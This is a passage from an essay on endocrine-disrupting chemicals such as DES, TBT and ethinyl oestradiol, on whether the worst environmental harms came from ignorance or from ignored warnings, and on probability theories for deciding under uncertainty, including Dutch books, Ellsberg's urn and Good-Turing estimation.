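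Age at exposure matters because hormones guide the growth of the reproductive organs and the brain. An adult often recovers once a dose of hormone wears off, but an organ that forms wrongly may stay that way. In *Long-Term Exposure to Environmental Concentrations of the Pharmaceutical Ethynylestradiol Causes Reproductive Failure*, Nash, Kime and colleagues (2004) kept zebrafish in water with 5 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per litre of the oestrogen used in contraceptive pills. Adults exposed for up to 40 days bred normally. Their offspring, exposed for life at the same concentration, laid 56 per cent fewer eggs, none of which were fertile. A laboratory that tested only adults would have judged that concentration harmless.

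### DES and the daughters

In 1938, the British chemist Charles Dodds and his colleagues announced diethylstilboestrol (DES), a cheap synthetic oestrogen. Doctors soon began prescribing it to pregnant women because they believed it prevented miscarriage.

Animal experiments had already produced warning signs. In 1932 Antoine Lacassagne in Paris reported that oestrogen injections gave male mice breast tumours, and he got the same result with DES in 1938. In 1939 and 1940 R. R. Greene and colleagues in Chicago reported that rats given oestrogens during pregnancy had young with malformed sexual organs.

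In 1953 William Dieckmann and colleagues at the University of Chicago published a trial in which 840 pregnant women took DES and 806 took a placebo. DES did not prevent miscarriages. The European Environment Agency writes that the data also showed the drug to be "positively harmful", though nobody seems to have appreciated this at the time. That judgment is partly hindsight, because the extra miscarriages, premature births and newborn deaths emerged only in a 1978 reanalysis. But the published result was reason enough to stop using DES in pregnancy, since even a small chance of unknown harm counts against a drug with no benefit. Manufacturers kept marketing it for pregnancy for another 18 years.

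In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston described eight young women with a vaginal cancer that was almost unknown at their age. They compared each patient with four healthy women born at about the same time in the same hospital. The mothers of seven of the eight patients had taken DES, and none of the 32 other mothers had. In each of those seven groups of five women, then, one had been exposed to DES. If the drug were irrelevant, she would have had a one in five chance of being the patient. The probability of this happening in all seven groups is:

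(1/5)⁷ = 1 in 78,125

The US Food and Drug Administration warned doctors against using DES in pregnancy later that year. The European Environment Agency therefore counts DES among the few cases in which a handful of patients led to prompt action. Such a quick response was possible only because the cancer was so rare. It struck roughly one in 1,000 exposed daughters. The same number of extra cases of a common cancer would probably have gone unnoticed.

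The agency's editors describe the effects on the next generation as a "complete surprise". That is fair for the cancer, which appeared in the patients' children some 15 to 20 years later. But the malformations that doctors also found in children exposed before birth should not have been a complete surprise, since Greene's rats had shown the same kind of damage. DES is strong evidence that the timing of exposure matters, but not that low doses do harm, because some women took more than 100 milligrams a day.

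### TBT, snails and oysters

From the 1960s boat owners used paint containing tributyltin (TBT) to keep barnacles and weed off their hulls. In 1970 a biologist found that female dogwhelks, a kind of sea snail, were growing penises in Plymouth Sound, a condition called imposex. Affected snails were more common close to the harbour. In severe cases the new tissue blocks the snail's egg duct and makes her sterile. Nobody identified TBT as the cause until the early 1980s, partly because chemists could not measure the small amounts involved. Scientists therefore saw the damage about ten years before they could explain it, unlike the damage from CFCs, whose mechanism they had described before anyone observed it.

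*Tributyltin (TBT) antifoulants*, by Santillo, Johnston and Langston, describes the collapse of oyster farming at Arcachon Bay, on the French Atlantic coast. Farmers there produced 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes of oysters a year until the mid-1970s. Over the next few years the number of pleasure boats rose from 7,500 to 15,000. Imposex had already nearly wiped out the oyster drill, a predatory snail that the farmers regarded as a pest. Then, from 1976, most of the oyster larvae died. Adult oysters grew deformed shells, some shaped like balls, and nobody would buy them. By 1981 production had fallen to 3,000 tonnes. France banned TBT paint on boats under 25 metres in 1982, and the oyster beds recovered within a few years. The imposex is better evidence of endocrine disruption than the oyster collapse, which was not clearly hormonal because TBT also poisons larvae and deforms shells directly.

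Regulators wrongly assumed that TBT did harm only at micrograms (millionths of a gram) per litre, as short tests of lethal doses had suggested. Britain therefore thought it was being careful in 1985 when it set a target of 20 nanograms per litre, a fiftieth of a microgram. But female dogwhelks can become sterile at 3 to 5 nanograms per litre. Britain cut the target to 2 nanograms four years later.

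The other assumption was that TBT would soon break down. Half of it disappears within days in nutrient-rich surface water, but this can take several years in mud, to which TBT binds. If it takes two years, 71 per cent remains after one year. Governments also exempted large ships at first because they spend most of their time on the open sea, but biologists later found imposex along North Sea shipping routes. An international ban came into force in September 2008, according to Professional Mariner.

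The European Environment Agency's two volumes contain conflicting views on whether France acted with precaution. Gee lists the French ban on TBT, which he dates to 1984, among the agency's five examples of precautionary action, while Santillo and colleagues deny that any measure against TBT was precautionary. France didn't wait for full proof, since it acted before anyone had reliably measured TBT in the bay, but it acted only after the farmers had lost at least 70 per cent of their production.

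### The pill and the fish

Ethinyl oestradiol, the oestrogen in most combined contraceptive pills, passes through women's bodies into sewage. Treatment works were not built to remove it. Jobling and Owen, in *Ethinyl oestradiol in the aquatic environment*, trace the British evidence back to 1978. That year, a biologist found eggs growing in the testes of 5 out of 26 male roach from the River Lea, near London, compared with a normal rate of about 1 in 1,000.

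The water authority gave untreated river water to female rats for a year, and it disrupted their reproductive cycles. Water partly treated for drinking had no such effect, so the Department of Health ruled out a danger to consumers. That conclusion was reasonable for people, but the fish lived in the untreated water. In 1985 other scientists, who had no access to these confidential results, measured steroid hormones in rivers and found them "far below therapeutic doses". This comparison was also more relevant to people drinking the water than to fish living in it.

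Later in the 1980s, government scientists put male trout in sewage effluent. Within two weeks, the level of a female yolk protein in the trout's blood had risen 100,000-fold. A contract between the ministries and the university involved kept the results unpublished until 1994.

In 2007 the Canadian biologist Karen Kidd and colleagues published the results of an experiment on a whole lake in Ontario. They added ethinyl oestradiol for three summers, at average concentrations of 6.1, 5.0 and 4.8 nanograms per litre, or about 12 milligrams in an Olympic swimming pool. Male fathead minnows began making yolk protein, their testes developed abnormally, and the population collapsed almost to extinction. Minnow populations in untreated lakes nearby did not collapse. After the additions stopped, the males returned to normal within three years and the population recovered in the fourth.

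The experiment proves that a few nanograms per litre can destroy a fish population, but not that this is happening in most rivers. Wedekind (2014), in *Fish populations surviving estrogen pollution*, puts the usual concentration in surface water at around 1 nanogram per litre, about a fifth of Kidd's dose, though researchers often report higher concentrations. The study that prompted Wedekind's commentary found that roach in some heavily polluted English rivers were still sustaining their numbers. Fathead minnows are also short-lived, so a few years of failed breeding affect them more than the same period would affect roach.

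The Environment Agency of England and Wales accepted in 2004 that steroid oestrogens needed controls. In 2012 the European Commission proposed a limit for ethinyl oestradiol in rivers, but an amendment postponed the decision until at least 2016. Jobling and Owen attribute the delay partly to the cost of removing trace amounts from sewage. By then the problem had shifted from ignorance to whether water users would pay to protect fish.

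### How Wingspread created a category

For years a different group of specialists worked on each of these findings. Gynaecologists studied DES, marine biologists studied snails, and others studied birds that failed to breed. In 1988 Theo Colborn, who was reviewing the condition of wildlife around the North American Great Lakes, concluded that predators were passing long-lived chemicals on to their young. The mothers often looked healthy, and the damage appeared in their offspring.

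In 1991 Colborn brought together 21 scientists from 15 disciplines at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin, where they coined the term "endocrine disruption". The term grouped chemicals by how they act in the body rather than by their structure, their use or the disease they cause. This grouping gave toxicologists a reason to check other chemicals for effects on hormones and to follow exposed offspring into adulthood.

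Much of the knowledge about endocrine disruption was old. Dodds reported in 1936 that nonylphenol acts like an oestrogen, but manufacturers began turning it into detergents on a large scale in the 1940s, perhaps without knowing of that work. Institutional ignorance of the effect lasted half a century, until Ana Soto and colleagues rediscovered it by accident and published it in 1991. Breast cancer cells in their laboratory had started multiplying without added oestrogen because nonylphenol was leaking out of plastic tubes.

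People are also tempted to blame endocrine disruptors for any reproductive problem because the category is broad. In 1992 Danish researchers combined 61 studies and reported that average sperm counts had fallen from 113 million per millilitre in 1940 to 66 million in 1990. Scientists still argued over whether the fall was real, and Jobling and Owen say that no theory of its cause has won wide acceptance. In November 2026 a joint report by the World Health Organization and the UN Environment Programme found that research since 2012 had strengthened and broadened the evidence that endocrine disruptors harm people and wildlife (announced in WHO's *Evidence mounts that exposure to hormone-disrupting chemicals starts before birth*, 2026).

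### The dispute over low doses

Nearly all toxicologists accept that powerful hormones such as ethinyl oestradiol act at very low concentrations. They disagree about whether weaker chemicals do too, and about whether a low dose can do harm that a higher dose does not. If it can, finding a harmless high dose and dividing it by 100 does not guarantee a safe dose.

In 1997 the biologist Frederick vom Saal and colleagues found that giving pregnant mice lower doses of DES enlarged their sons' prostates, while the highest dose shrank them. This could happen because cells remove receptors when there is too much hormone, or because a high dose poisons the tissue that a low dose stimulates. The same group reported that bisphenol A, a weak oestrogen used in plastics, enlarged the prostate by about a third at doses as low as 2 micrograms per kilogram of body weight.

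Two teams led by industry scientists repeated the bisphenol A experiment and found no enlargement. But neither team got an effect from the low dose of DES they had included as a check. Vom Saal argued that their experiments therefore could not have detected the effect. Sceptics could answer that the original DES result might be unreliable.

American agencies and university scientists tried to settle the dispute over bisphenol A with a large joint project, CLARITY-BPA. The government's rat study, published in 2018, tested five doses from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram a day. In one group of females, breast tumours were more common at the lowest dose but not at the higher ones. Government scientists doubted that bisphenol A was the cause, because the tumours did not increase with dose. Several of the university scientists thought this was the pattern to expect from a hormone.

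Both readings are reasonable, and the experiment cannot show which is right. Scientists who compare many organs at five doses will find some differences by chance. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 100 comparisons of groups that do not really differ produce about five false alarms. But if scientists dismiss every effect that does not increase with dose, they can never discover a harm that peaks at low doses. The best remedy is to repeat the experiment with more animals, after stating which organ and dose will count.

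European regulators also disagree about bisphenol A. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its safe daily intake by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, because of changes in the immune cells of mice. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment objected that nobody had shown these changes to be harmful, and set a limit 1,000 times higher. The disagreement is partly about what counts as harm, so more measurements alone may not end it. The European Union banned bisphenol A from most food packaging in December 2024.

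### The EU's hazard classes in 2026

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/707* (2023) made endocrine disruption a separate hazard class, with one version for human health and another for the environment. Category 1 covers known or presumed disruptors, and category 2 covers suspected ones. Both categories require evidence that the substance acts on the hormone system, that it harms an animal or its descendants, and that there is a plausible biological link between the two.

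Since 1 November 2026 companies have had to apply the new hazard classes to substances already on the market, as they have for new substances since May 2025. Mixtures already on sale have until May 2028, according to Sagentia's *EU CLP regulation new rules to classify endocrine disruptors and persistent chemicals*. Before the November 2026 deadline, a company could leave its registration file at the default entry, "hazard class not assessed". Palermo (2026), in *New CLP Hazard Classes*, reports that the European Chemicals Agency will no longer accept this, and that a company which does not classify a substance should explain why. If the reason is a lack of data, the explanation puts that gap on record.

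Official classifications, which bind every company, are only beginning. Hencke's *EU empfiehlt neue Einstufungen für bedenkliche Chemikalien* (2026) reports that the agency's risk committee has recommended the endocrine classes for the first time, for propylparaben and for resorcinol, an ingredient of some cosmetics. The Commission must still write these recommendations into law. The Commission also missed a deadline of 11 June 2026 for transferring more than a hundred substances that regulators had already identified under other EU rules, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman's *Inclusion of Over a Hundred Endocrine Disruptors and PBT/vPvB Substances*. Some of these substances were listed for persistence rather than for effects on hormones. A consultation on the transfer closed on 24 November, according to the Norwegian Environment Agency's *Oppdatering av CLP-forordningen* (2026).

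In principle, the legal definition covers any effect on any hormone, but European guidance from 2018 concentrates on oestrogens, androgens (male hormones), thyroid hormones and steroid production, because these have the best-developed test methods. The classification rules require companies to weigh the available information, but do not themselves require new tests for endocrine effects, so an untested disruptor may carry no warning.

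Biologists first thought TBT caused imposex by upsetting the balance of steroid hormones, but experiments published in 2004 pointed to the retinoid X receptor, which is outside the four areas in the guidance. A new chemical that acted in the same way could pass all the tests for those four. Even if somebody noticed the damage, the law would require a link that is "consistent with existing scientific knowledge", which would have been hard to show for TBT in 1970. Regulators could still restrict such a chemical for harming reproduction, without knowing how it does so. In 2016 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which publishes standard test methods, adopted two tests that count the offspring of freshwater snails. These tests could reveal damage through an unknown pathway, but only if the hormones of the species tested respond as the dogwhelk's do.

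## Did the worst harms come from ignorance or from ignored warnings?

In 2016, Stirling argued that the mechanisms and outcomes of ozone depletion, BSE and endocrine disruption were unexpected, not just misjudged in size or likelihood. He did not write that most harms begin this way, or that these three did the most damage. The same paper lists products whose established makers interpreted scientific uncertainty to suit themselves, including asbestos, benzene, leaded petrol and tobacco. The list also includes endocrine disruptors and CFCs, which deplete ozone, so two of his three examples of ignorance are also examples of vested interest. The same case can involve ignorance at one date and vested interest at another.

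The first *Late lessons* volume, which Stirling co-edited, collected much of the evidence against a broader version of the claim. Its editors write that in many of the cases "adequate information about potential hazards was available" well before regulators took decisive action. According to the European Environment Agency's *Conclusions*, the costly results of inaction were only "sometimes" unforeseeable.

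### Who did not know?

The agency's distinction between societal and institutional ignorance helps sort the cases. Before 1974 nobody knew that CFCs could destroy ozone, so the ignorance was societal. The petrol additive MTBE is a clear case of institutional ignorance. Oil companies used it to replace lead on the advice of specialists in engines, air pollution and oil chemistry, who did not work on water. It then leaked into groundwater, where it persists and makes the water taste and smell foul. *The Need to Account for Uncertainty in Public Decision Making* (Harremoës, 2003) points out that these properties had been in scientific papers since the 1960s and in textbooks since the 1970s.

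The European Environment Agency finds institutional ignorance in most of its case studies and societal ignorance in many. But officials who receive a warning and do nothing, as happened with asbestos, are neglectful rather than ignorant. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. Two other women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. According to Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, these reports circulated widely among policymakers and politicians, who ignored them without refuting them.

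Neglect can be hard to distinguish from institutional ignorance long afterwards. In 1940 and 1941 benzene poisoned 60 workers at a single Swedish raincoat factory, and observers at the time blamed the managers' lack of knowledge. Infante, in *Benzene*, finds this "incomprehensible" because a Swedish doctor had described benzene poisoning in the same industry in 1897. But Infante's opening paragraph places the 1897 cases in bicycle tyre manufacture. A raincoat manager could easily have missed a forty-year-old report about tyres, although by then doctors in many countries had published similar cases.

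### Twelve cases compared

The table lists twelve cases from the two volumes. "Avoidable harm" means harm that people could have prevented by acting on the first credible warning. The last two columns are judgements, based on whether anyone had described the harm closely enough for others to know what to look for.

| Case | First credible warning | First effective action | Knowledge when wide use began | Knowledge during most of the avoidable harm |
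|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene at work | 1897, bone marrow disease | 1987, US limit of 1 part per million | Strict uncertainty | Risk |
| Asbestos | 1898, lung damage | 1980s, stricter British controls | Societal ignorance | Risk |
| Leaded petrol | 1925, public health scientists | 1970s, US reductions | Strict uncertainty | Strict uncertainty |
| PCBs | 1930s, sick workers | 1970s, national restrictions | Societal ignorance | Risk for workers, ignorance of the spread through wildlife |
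| DES in pregnancy | 1939, malformed rats | 1971, US warning to doctors | Societal ignorance of the cancer | Societal ignorance of the cancer |
| Antibiotics in animal feed | 1960s, British scientists | 1999, EU ban | Strict uncertainty | Strict uncertainty |
| DBCP, a pesticide | 1961, shrunken testes in rats | 1977, US restrictions | Societal ignorance | Strict uncertainty |
| MTBE in petrol | 1960s, published chemistry | 1999, California orders its removal | Institutional ignorance | Institutional ignorance |
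| TBT at Arcachon | 1970, deformed snails in England | 1982, French ban on small boats | Societal ignorance | Societal ignorance |
| CFCs | 1974, Molina and Rowland | 1987, Montreal Protocol | Societal ignorance | Strict uncertainty |
| BSE | 1986, first diagnosis | 1989, ban on brains in food | Societal ignorance | Strict uncertainty |
| Fukushima | 2008, operator's own estimate | None before the accident | Strict uncertainty | Strict uncertainty |

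Seven of the twelve cases began in societal ignorance, which supports Stirling. But in eight of the twelve, people already knew about the harm when most of the avoidable damage occurred.

These results depend on which event counts as the first warning. The European Environment Agency counts DBCP among the cases in which regulators acted quickly, because they restricted it soon after a handful of workers turned out to have low sperm counts. If the earlier rat experiments count as the first warning, regulators took sixteen years to act. An early date can also be wrong. The agency dates the first skin disease caused by PCBs to 1899, thirty years before companies began making PCBs in quantity, so other chlorinated chemicals must have caused those cases.

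### How much harm came after the warning?

Counting cases gives small and large disasters equal weight. The share of each harm that came after the warning would be a better measure, but few researchers have tried to estimate it. For CFCs, more than half of all production came after the 1974 warning.

Asbestos provides the best estimate in deaths and illness. In 1960 doctors in South Africa published 47 cases of mesothelioma, the asbestos cancer, and had found earlier contact with asbestos in all but two. Some of the patients had played on waste dumps as children. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause, yet imports into what is now the European Union did not peak until the mid-1970s. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. Gee and Greenberg cite a study for Greenpeace Netherlands which estimated that a ban in 1965 would have spared 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected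 between 1969 and 2030:

34,000 ÷ 52,600 = 0.65

On this estimate, about two thirds of the victims became ill because action was delayed after the danger was known. The figure is probably too high, because it assumes a complete ban at a time when some uses had no good substitute. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* still described outlawing asbestos in all circumstances as "ludicrous".

The remaining third does not measure the effect of ignorance either. In 1930 two British officials reported that 66 per cent of asbestos workers with at least twenty years' service had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The government introduced dust controls the next year, but brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969. Proper enforcement would have prevented some mesotheliomas decades before anyone connected this cancer with asbestos.

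Doctors knew by the late 1930s that PCBs made workers ill. Stricter controls to protect workers might also have limited the contamination of wildlife, which nobody expected. Similarly, if doctors had stopped prescribing DES after the 1953 trial, they would also have prevented cancers that nobody foresaw. Ignorance and neglect both contributed in these cases, because people did not know about the worse harm but could have prevented much of it by acting on what they did know. There was no such opportunity with CFCs, which had shown no lesser harm that would have justified restricting them.

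Benzene is the clearest case of harm from delay in acting on a known danger. After Infante and colleagues found that workers who made a rubber food wrap had five to ten times the usual risk of leukaemia, the US Department of Labor tried in 1977 to cut the legal limit from 10 parts per million to 1. The petroleum industry challenged the new limit in court, and in 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the department first needed evidence of a "significant risk". The limit took effect only in 1987. Infante and a co-author estimate that the ten-year delay will eventually have caused 198 deaths from leukaemia and 77 from multiple myeloma, another blood cancer. These figures depend on a disputed model of how risk rises with exposure, and Infante took part in the dispute. He considers the precautionary principle "not relevant" to benzene at work because the danger was already so well known.

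### Known hazards with the wrong numbers

Stirling contrasts ignorance with optimistic calculation, which did lead to some disasters. One example is Fukushima, which the 2013 volume covers in a chapter on nuclear accidents, along with Chernobyl. Engineers considered tsunamis when they designed the Fukushima Daiichi plant in the 1960s, and by 2011 its defences were meant to withstand a wave of about 6 metres. In 2008 the operator, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. It asked outside engineers to review the method and had not raised the defences when a wave of about 14 metres arrived in March 2011. A tsunami of that size was a known possibility, but the people in charge treated it as too unlikely to act on.

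Smaller errors of this kind appear elsewhere in the two volumes. American regulators underestimated how much petrol, and therefore MTBE, would leak from filling stations' underground tanks. In 1969 Britain set a limit of 2 million asbestos fibres per cubic metre of factory air. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later calculated that one worker in ten would get asbestosis at that level. The officials who set the limit also left out lung cancer and mesothelioma, which researchers had linked to asbestos by 1969.

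### Hindsight and the choice of cases

The *Late lessons* collection cannot show what share of all harms comes from ignorance. According to the European Environment Agency's *Introduction*, the editors of the first volume chose well-known hazards with enough evidence to judge how governments had performed. This excludes harms that nobody has yet traced to a cause, and harms that came without warning would have been a poor fit for a book about early warnings. The selection therefore makes ignored warnings look more common than they are.

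Many of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Greenberg, for example, had helped set up Britain's first register of mesothelioma cases. The editors disclosed this and asked for judgements based on "the spirit of the times" rather than hindsight. But a person who was right in 1965 may struggle to remember how doubtful the evidence looked to others.

Suppose companies introduce 1,000 new products and 50 of them are seriously harmful. Scientists raise an early alarm about 45 of the harmful products, and also about 95 of the 950 harmless ones. A historian who later studies the 50 disasters will find that scientists had warned about 90 per cent of them. But an official at the time faces 140 alarms, of which only 45, about a third, are correct, and cannot tell which ones. A roughly one-in-three chance of serious harm would still be a strong reason to investigate every alarm,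 but a weaker reason to ban all 140 products.

Nobody knows how many warnings prove false. For the European Environment Agency's first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution. They pointed to an American booklet with about 25, but did not accept an invitation to write up the strongest half dozen. For the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four as real false alarms. This is useful evidence that regulators seldom act against imaginary hazards, but it is little help in estimating how many warnings officials have ignored without any harm following, because nobody lists those.

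Judges have also struggled with hindsight. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen for failing to prevent the Fukushima accident. In 2025 a higher court overturned the order and ruled that the tsunami estimates had not given the executives enough reason to expect such a wave.

Only some delays can be excused on the grounds that the danger is clearer in hindsight. In 1898 an official might reasonably have wanted more evidence than Deane's report before restricting asbestos, but the report was enough to justify examining the workers. After the 1930 survey, nobody could fairly call the danger speculative.

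### Which harms were the worst?

Stirling's three examples are not the worst cases in the collection by number of deaths. Variant CJD has killed 233 people. For asbestos, Gee and Greenberg give a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over 35 years, most of them from exposure that continued long after the first warnings. If "worst" means most surprising, the claim that the worst harms came from ignorance is true by definition, because surprises come from ignorance.

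A more useful measure is how bad a harm could have become before anyone noticed it. Ozone depletion ranks very high, because if manufacturers had used bromine compounds instead of CFCs, the damage might have been catastrophic before scientists understood it. Officials who neglect a known danger can at least estimate what they are risking, which nobody could have done for CFCs in 1930.

Stirling is therefore right that his three examples began in ignorance, except that there was reason to expect the danger of BSE to people and the malformations from DES. But ignorance explains too little about the worst harms in general, because most of the avoidable damage from asbestos, benzene, leaded petrol and CFCs came after someone had described the danger.

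The other half of Stirling's claim, that miscalculated probabilities were not the main problem, is better supported. Fukushima is a counterexample, but a more accurate probability would not have made British officials enforce the asbestos rules of 1931. If governments had acted promptly on every sound warning, they would have prevented most of the asbestos deaths, but they would still have allowed CFC production until 1974, because there was no sound warning about CFCs before then.

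## Can probability describe possibilities nobody has thought of?

In 1930 nobody could have estimated the probability that a refrigerator coolant would destroy ozone, because nobody had thought of that possibility. Stirling holds that probability is the wrong tool for both ignorance and strict uncertainty. Many statisticians and economists disagree about strict uncertainty. In their view, a probability measures how strongly a person believes something, so anyone who can name an outcome can give it a probability, however thin the evidence. Outcomes that nobody can name are a harder problem, and researchers have tried several ways to deal with them.

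### Probability as the fair price of a bet

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out this view separately in the 1920s and 1930s. The American statistician Leonard Savage built a full theory of decisions on it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). All three inferred people's beliefs from their bets. Take the dispute over whether the liver cancer risk from Solvent K falls in proportion to the dose or disappears below a threshold. Suppose an official thinks 20 cents is a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if the risk is proportional. Then the official's probability for "proportional" is 20 per cent, even if there is no record of similar cases.

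With that number the official can treat strict uncertainty as risk. The fluid costs 6,000 working days a year if the risk is proportional and 1,000 if there is a threshold, so the official expects:

0.2 × 6,000 + 0.8 × 1,000 = 2,000 days

Oehmen and Kwakkel date this challenge to Knight's distinction to the mid-1950s and say that it greatly increased the use of risk-based methods.

People who bet on their beliefs have a reason to keep their probabilities consistent. Suppose the official gave 60 per cent to "proportional" and 50 per cent to "threshold", and those were the only possibilities. A bookmaker could sell the official both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one would pay $1, so the official would lose 10 cents either way. If the figures were 40 and 50 per cent, the bookmaker could buy both tickets from the official for 90 cents and collect $1. Gamblers call this a Dutch book, a set of bets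 that guarantees a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, anyone whose betting prices break the rules of probability is vulnerable to one. Two mathematicians proved in 1955 that people who follow the rules are safe, given suitable limits on the bets.

The same article lists several objections. People can refuse to bet, or may never meet such a bookmaker. And if a bookmaker took the other side of the bets, they would be sure to profit. Regulators cannot refuse to bet as easily, because approving a chemical and banning it are both gambles.

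A more serious limitation is that the argument cannot show which probabilities to hold. A toxicologist who gives "proportional" a probability of 20 per cent expects 2,000 lost days, and a colleague who gives it 80 per cent expects 5,000. Both have consistent beliefs, so no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against either. But a regulator also wants to know whether the evidence supports those beliefs, which is what Stirling means by a sound basis for probabilities.

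Stirling weakens this case by quoting de Finetti in support of it. Stirling writes that outside the cell for risk, probabilities, in de Finetti's words, "do not exist". De Finetti printed that slogan in capitals in his 1974 preface, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reprints, and compared belief in probability to belief in phlogiston, fairies and witches. He meant only that probabilities do not exist independently of anyone's beliefs, as Nau (2001) also explains in *De Finetti was Right*. He applied this to every event, including the spin of a roulette wheel, but thought people could use subjective probabilities for anything they were unsure of, even the digits of π. On his view, objective probabilities are missing from all four cells of Stirling's matrix, and subjective ones are available wherever somebody can name the outcome.

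### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known challenge to Savage came from Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. Imagine an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion nobody has revealed. You draw one ball and can win $100:

| Bet | Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
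| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer A to B, and D to C. Let b be the probability that someone gives to black. The chance of winning is 1/3 for A and b for B, so preferring A to B implies that b is less than 1/3. The chance of winning is 1 − b for C and 2/3 for D, so preferring D to C implies that b is more than 1/3. No number is both, so these people cannot be choosing according to any probability for black.

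Ellsberg put such choices to leading economists and statisticians and gave them time to reconsider. Some followed Savage's rules, but others, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, broke them and stood by their answers. Ellsberg (1961) observed in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than they believe them to be.

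He proposed a rule that fits this behaviour. It scores each bet by a weighted average of its best-estimate chance and its worst-case chance, with more weight on the best estimate the more you trust it. With equal weights, and a best estimate that the 60 balls divide evenly, A scores higher than B (1/3 against 1/6) and D scores higher than C (2/3 against 1/2).

The statistician Howard Raiffa replied that a player can toss a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow. The chance of winning is then half of 2/3, or 1/3, the same as for red, whatever the mixture in the urn. A player who can do this has no reason to fear the unknown mixture. The reply is less help to a regulator, who cannot toss a coin to decide whether workers are harmed by low doses or only by high ones.

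Ellsberg called this situation "ambiguity", but in the terms used here it is strict uncertainty, because everybody knows that the ball drawn from the urn will be red, black or yellow. His experiment shows that thoughtful people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. It does not address how they should bet if the urn might also contain a colour nobody has mentioned.

### Small worlds and ranges

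Savage limited his theory to what he called small worlds, in which someone can set out all the relevant possibilities. He explained this limit by contrasting two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Following the first one fully would mean listing everything that might happen and choosing one plan for all of it. In a passage quoted in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage wrote that it is "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" in this way, or to play chess.

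The rules of chess determine every possible game, but there are too many games to compare. A family planning a picnic can think of rain and wasps, but something they never considered may also spoil the day. A faster computer can compare more chess games, but it can't identify what the family has overlooked. The file on Solvent K described a small world limited to burns, lung irritation and poisoning, which did not include what happened to the calves.

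Someone who accepts Keynes's doubts about exact figures can use a range of probabilities instead. Ha-Duong gives the example of a person who pays 30 euros for a ticket that might win 100, and later sells it for 50. The ticket was worth between 30 and 50 euros to this person, which puts the probability of winning between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing more exact can be inferred from the two prices. The statistician Peter Walley published a full mathematical theory of such "imprecise probabilities" in 1991. For Solvent K, the range for liver cancer would run from zero to 1 in 10,000 per worker per year.

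Giving a range is more honest than inventing a precise figure, but it often leaves a choice unsettled. If a safety measure would prevent all the cancers and cost the equivalent of 2,000 working days a year, it would save between 0 and 5,000 days, so it could be well worth buying or a waste. A range can also be given only for an outcome that someone has thought of. Ha-Duong points out that most theories of uncertainty assume the list of outcomes is complete.

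### Adding "something else" to the list

When Solvent K went on sale, nobody could have bet that it would harm calves, because nobody had thought of that possibility. But people could have bet that someone would discover a harm missing from the file, and that bet would have been clear enough for a court to settle twenty years later. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, builds a theory on this difference. People can have beliefs about whether the next thing they meet will be new to them, even though they cannot have beliefs about a specific object they are unaware of.

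The simplest way to include such a belief is to add a catch-all hypothesis, an extra line on the list for "something else". Ha-Duong describes a related idea, transferable belief theory, which lets an analyst assign some weight to events not on the list. The regulator of Solvent K might have reserved 5 per cent for unlisted harm and divided the remaining 95 per cent among the known possibilities.

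It becomes hard to use when evidence arrives. Suppose a vet examining the stunted calves gives 60 per cent to an infection, 35 per cent to poor feed and 5 per cent to something else. The vet then notices that the calves on the lowest fields are the worst affected. Such a pattern would appear, say, in 20 per cent of infections and 10 per cent of feed problems. To update the 5 per cent, the vet must also know how often "something else" would produce it. A chemical in floodwater would produce it nearly always, and an inherited defect hardly ever. With a figure of 100 per cent, the probability of something else rises to:

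(0.05 × 1) ÷ (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.24

With a figure of 10 per cent it falls to 0.03. The vet can't choose between these figures without some idea of what the something else is, and then it would no longer be unknown. The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that estimating such figures would require predicting the future course of science.

Salmon recommended comparing only the hypotheses that somebody has stated. The vet can still work out that infection is now about 3.4 times as likely as poor feed, up from 1.7 times, because the catch-all does not affect that comparison. But infection can be much more likely than poor feed even when both explanations are wrong. The catch-all is a useful reminder that the probabilities of the named hypotheses should not add up to 100 per cent, as long as nobody expects to be able to update the leftover probability sensibly from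 evidence.

### Counting the events that happened once

Where there is a long record of past events, the size of the leftover need not be a guess. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had broken German codes during the war. Suppose a safety office has recorded 1,000 incidents and sorted them into types, of which 30 have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is about:

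30 ÷ 1,000 = 3 per cent

We can see why by treating each of the 1,000 reports in turn as the last to arrive. For 970 of them, the office would already have seen another incident of the same type, and the other 30 would have been new. If the next incident arises in the same way as the earlier ones, it has about a 30 in 1,000 chance of being a new type. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many species their traps have missed.

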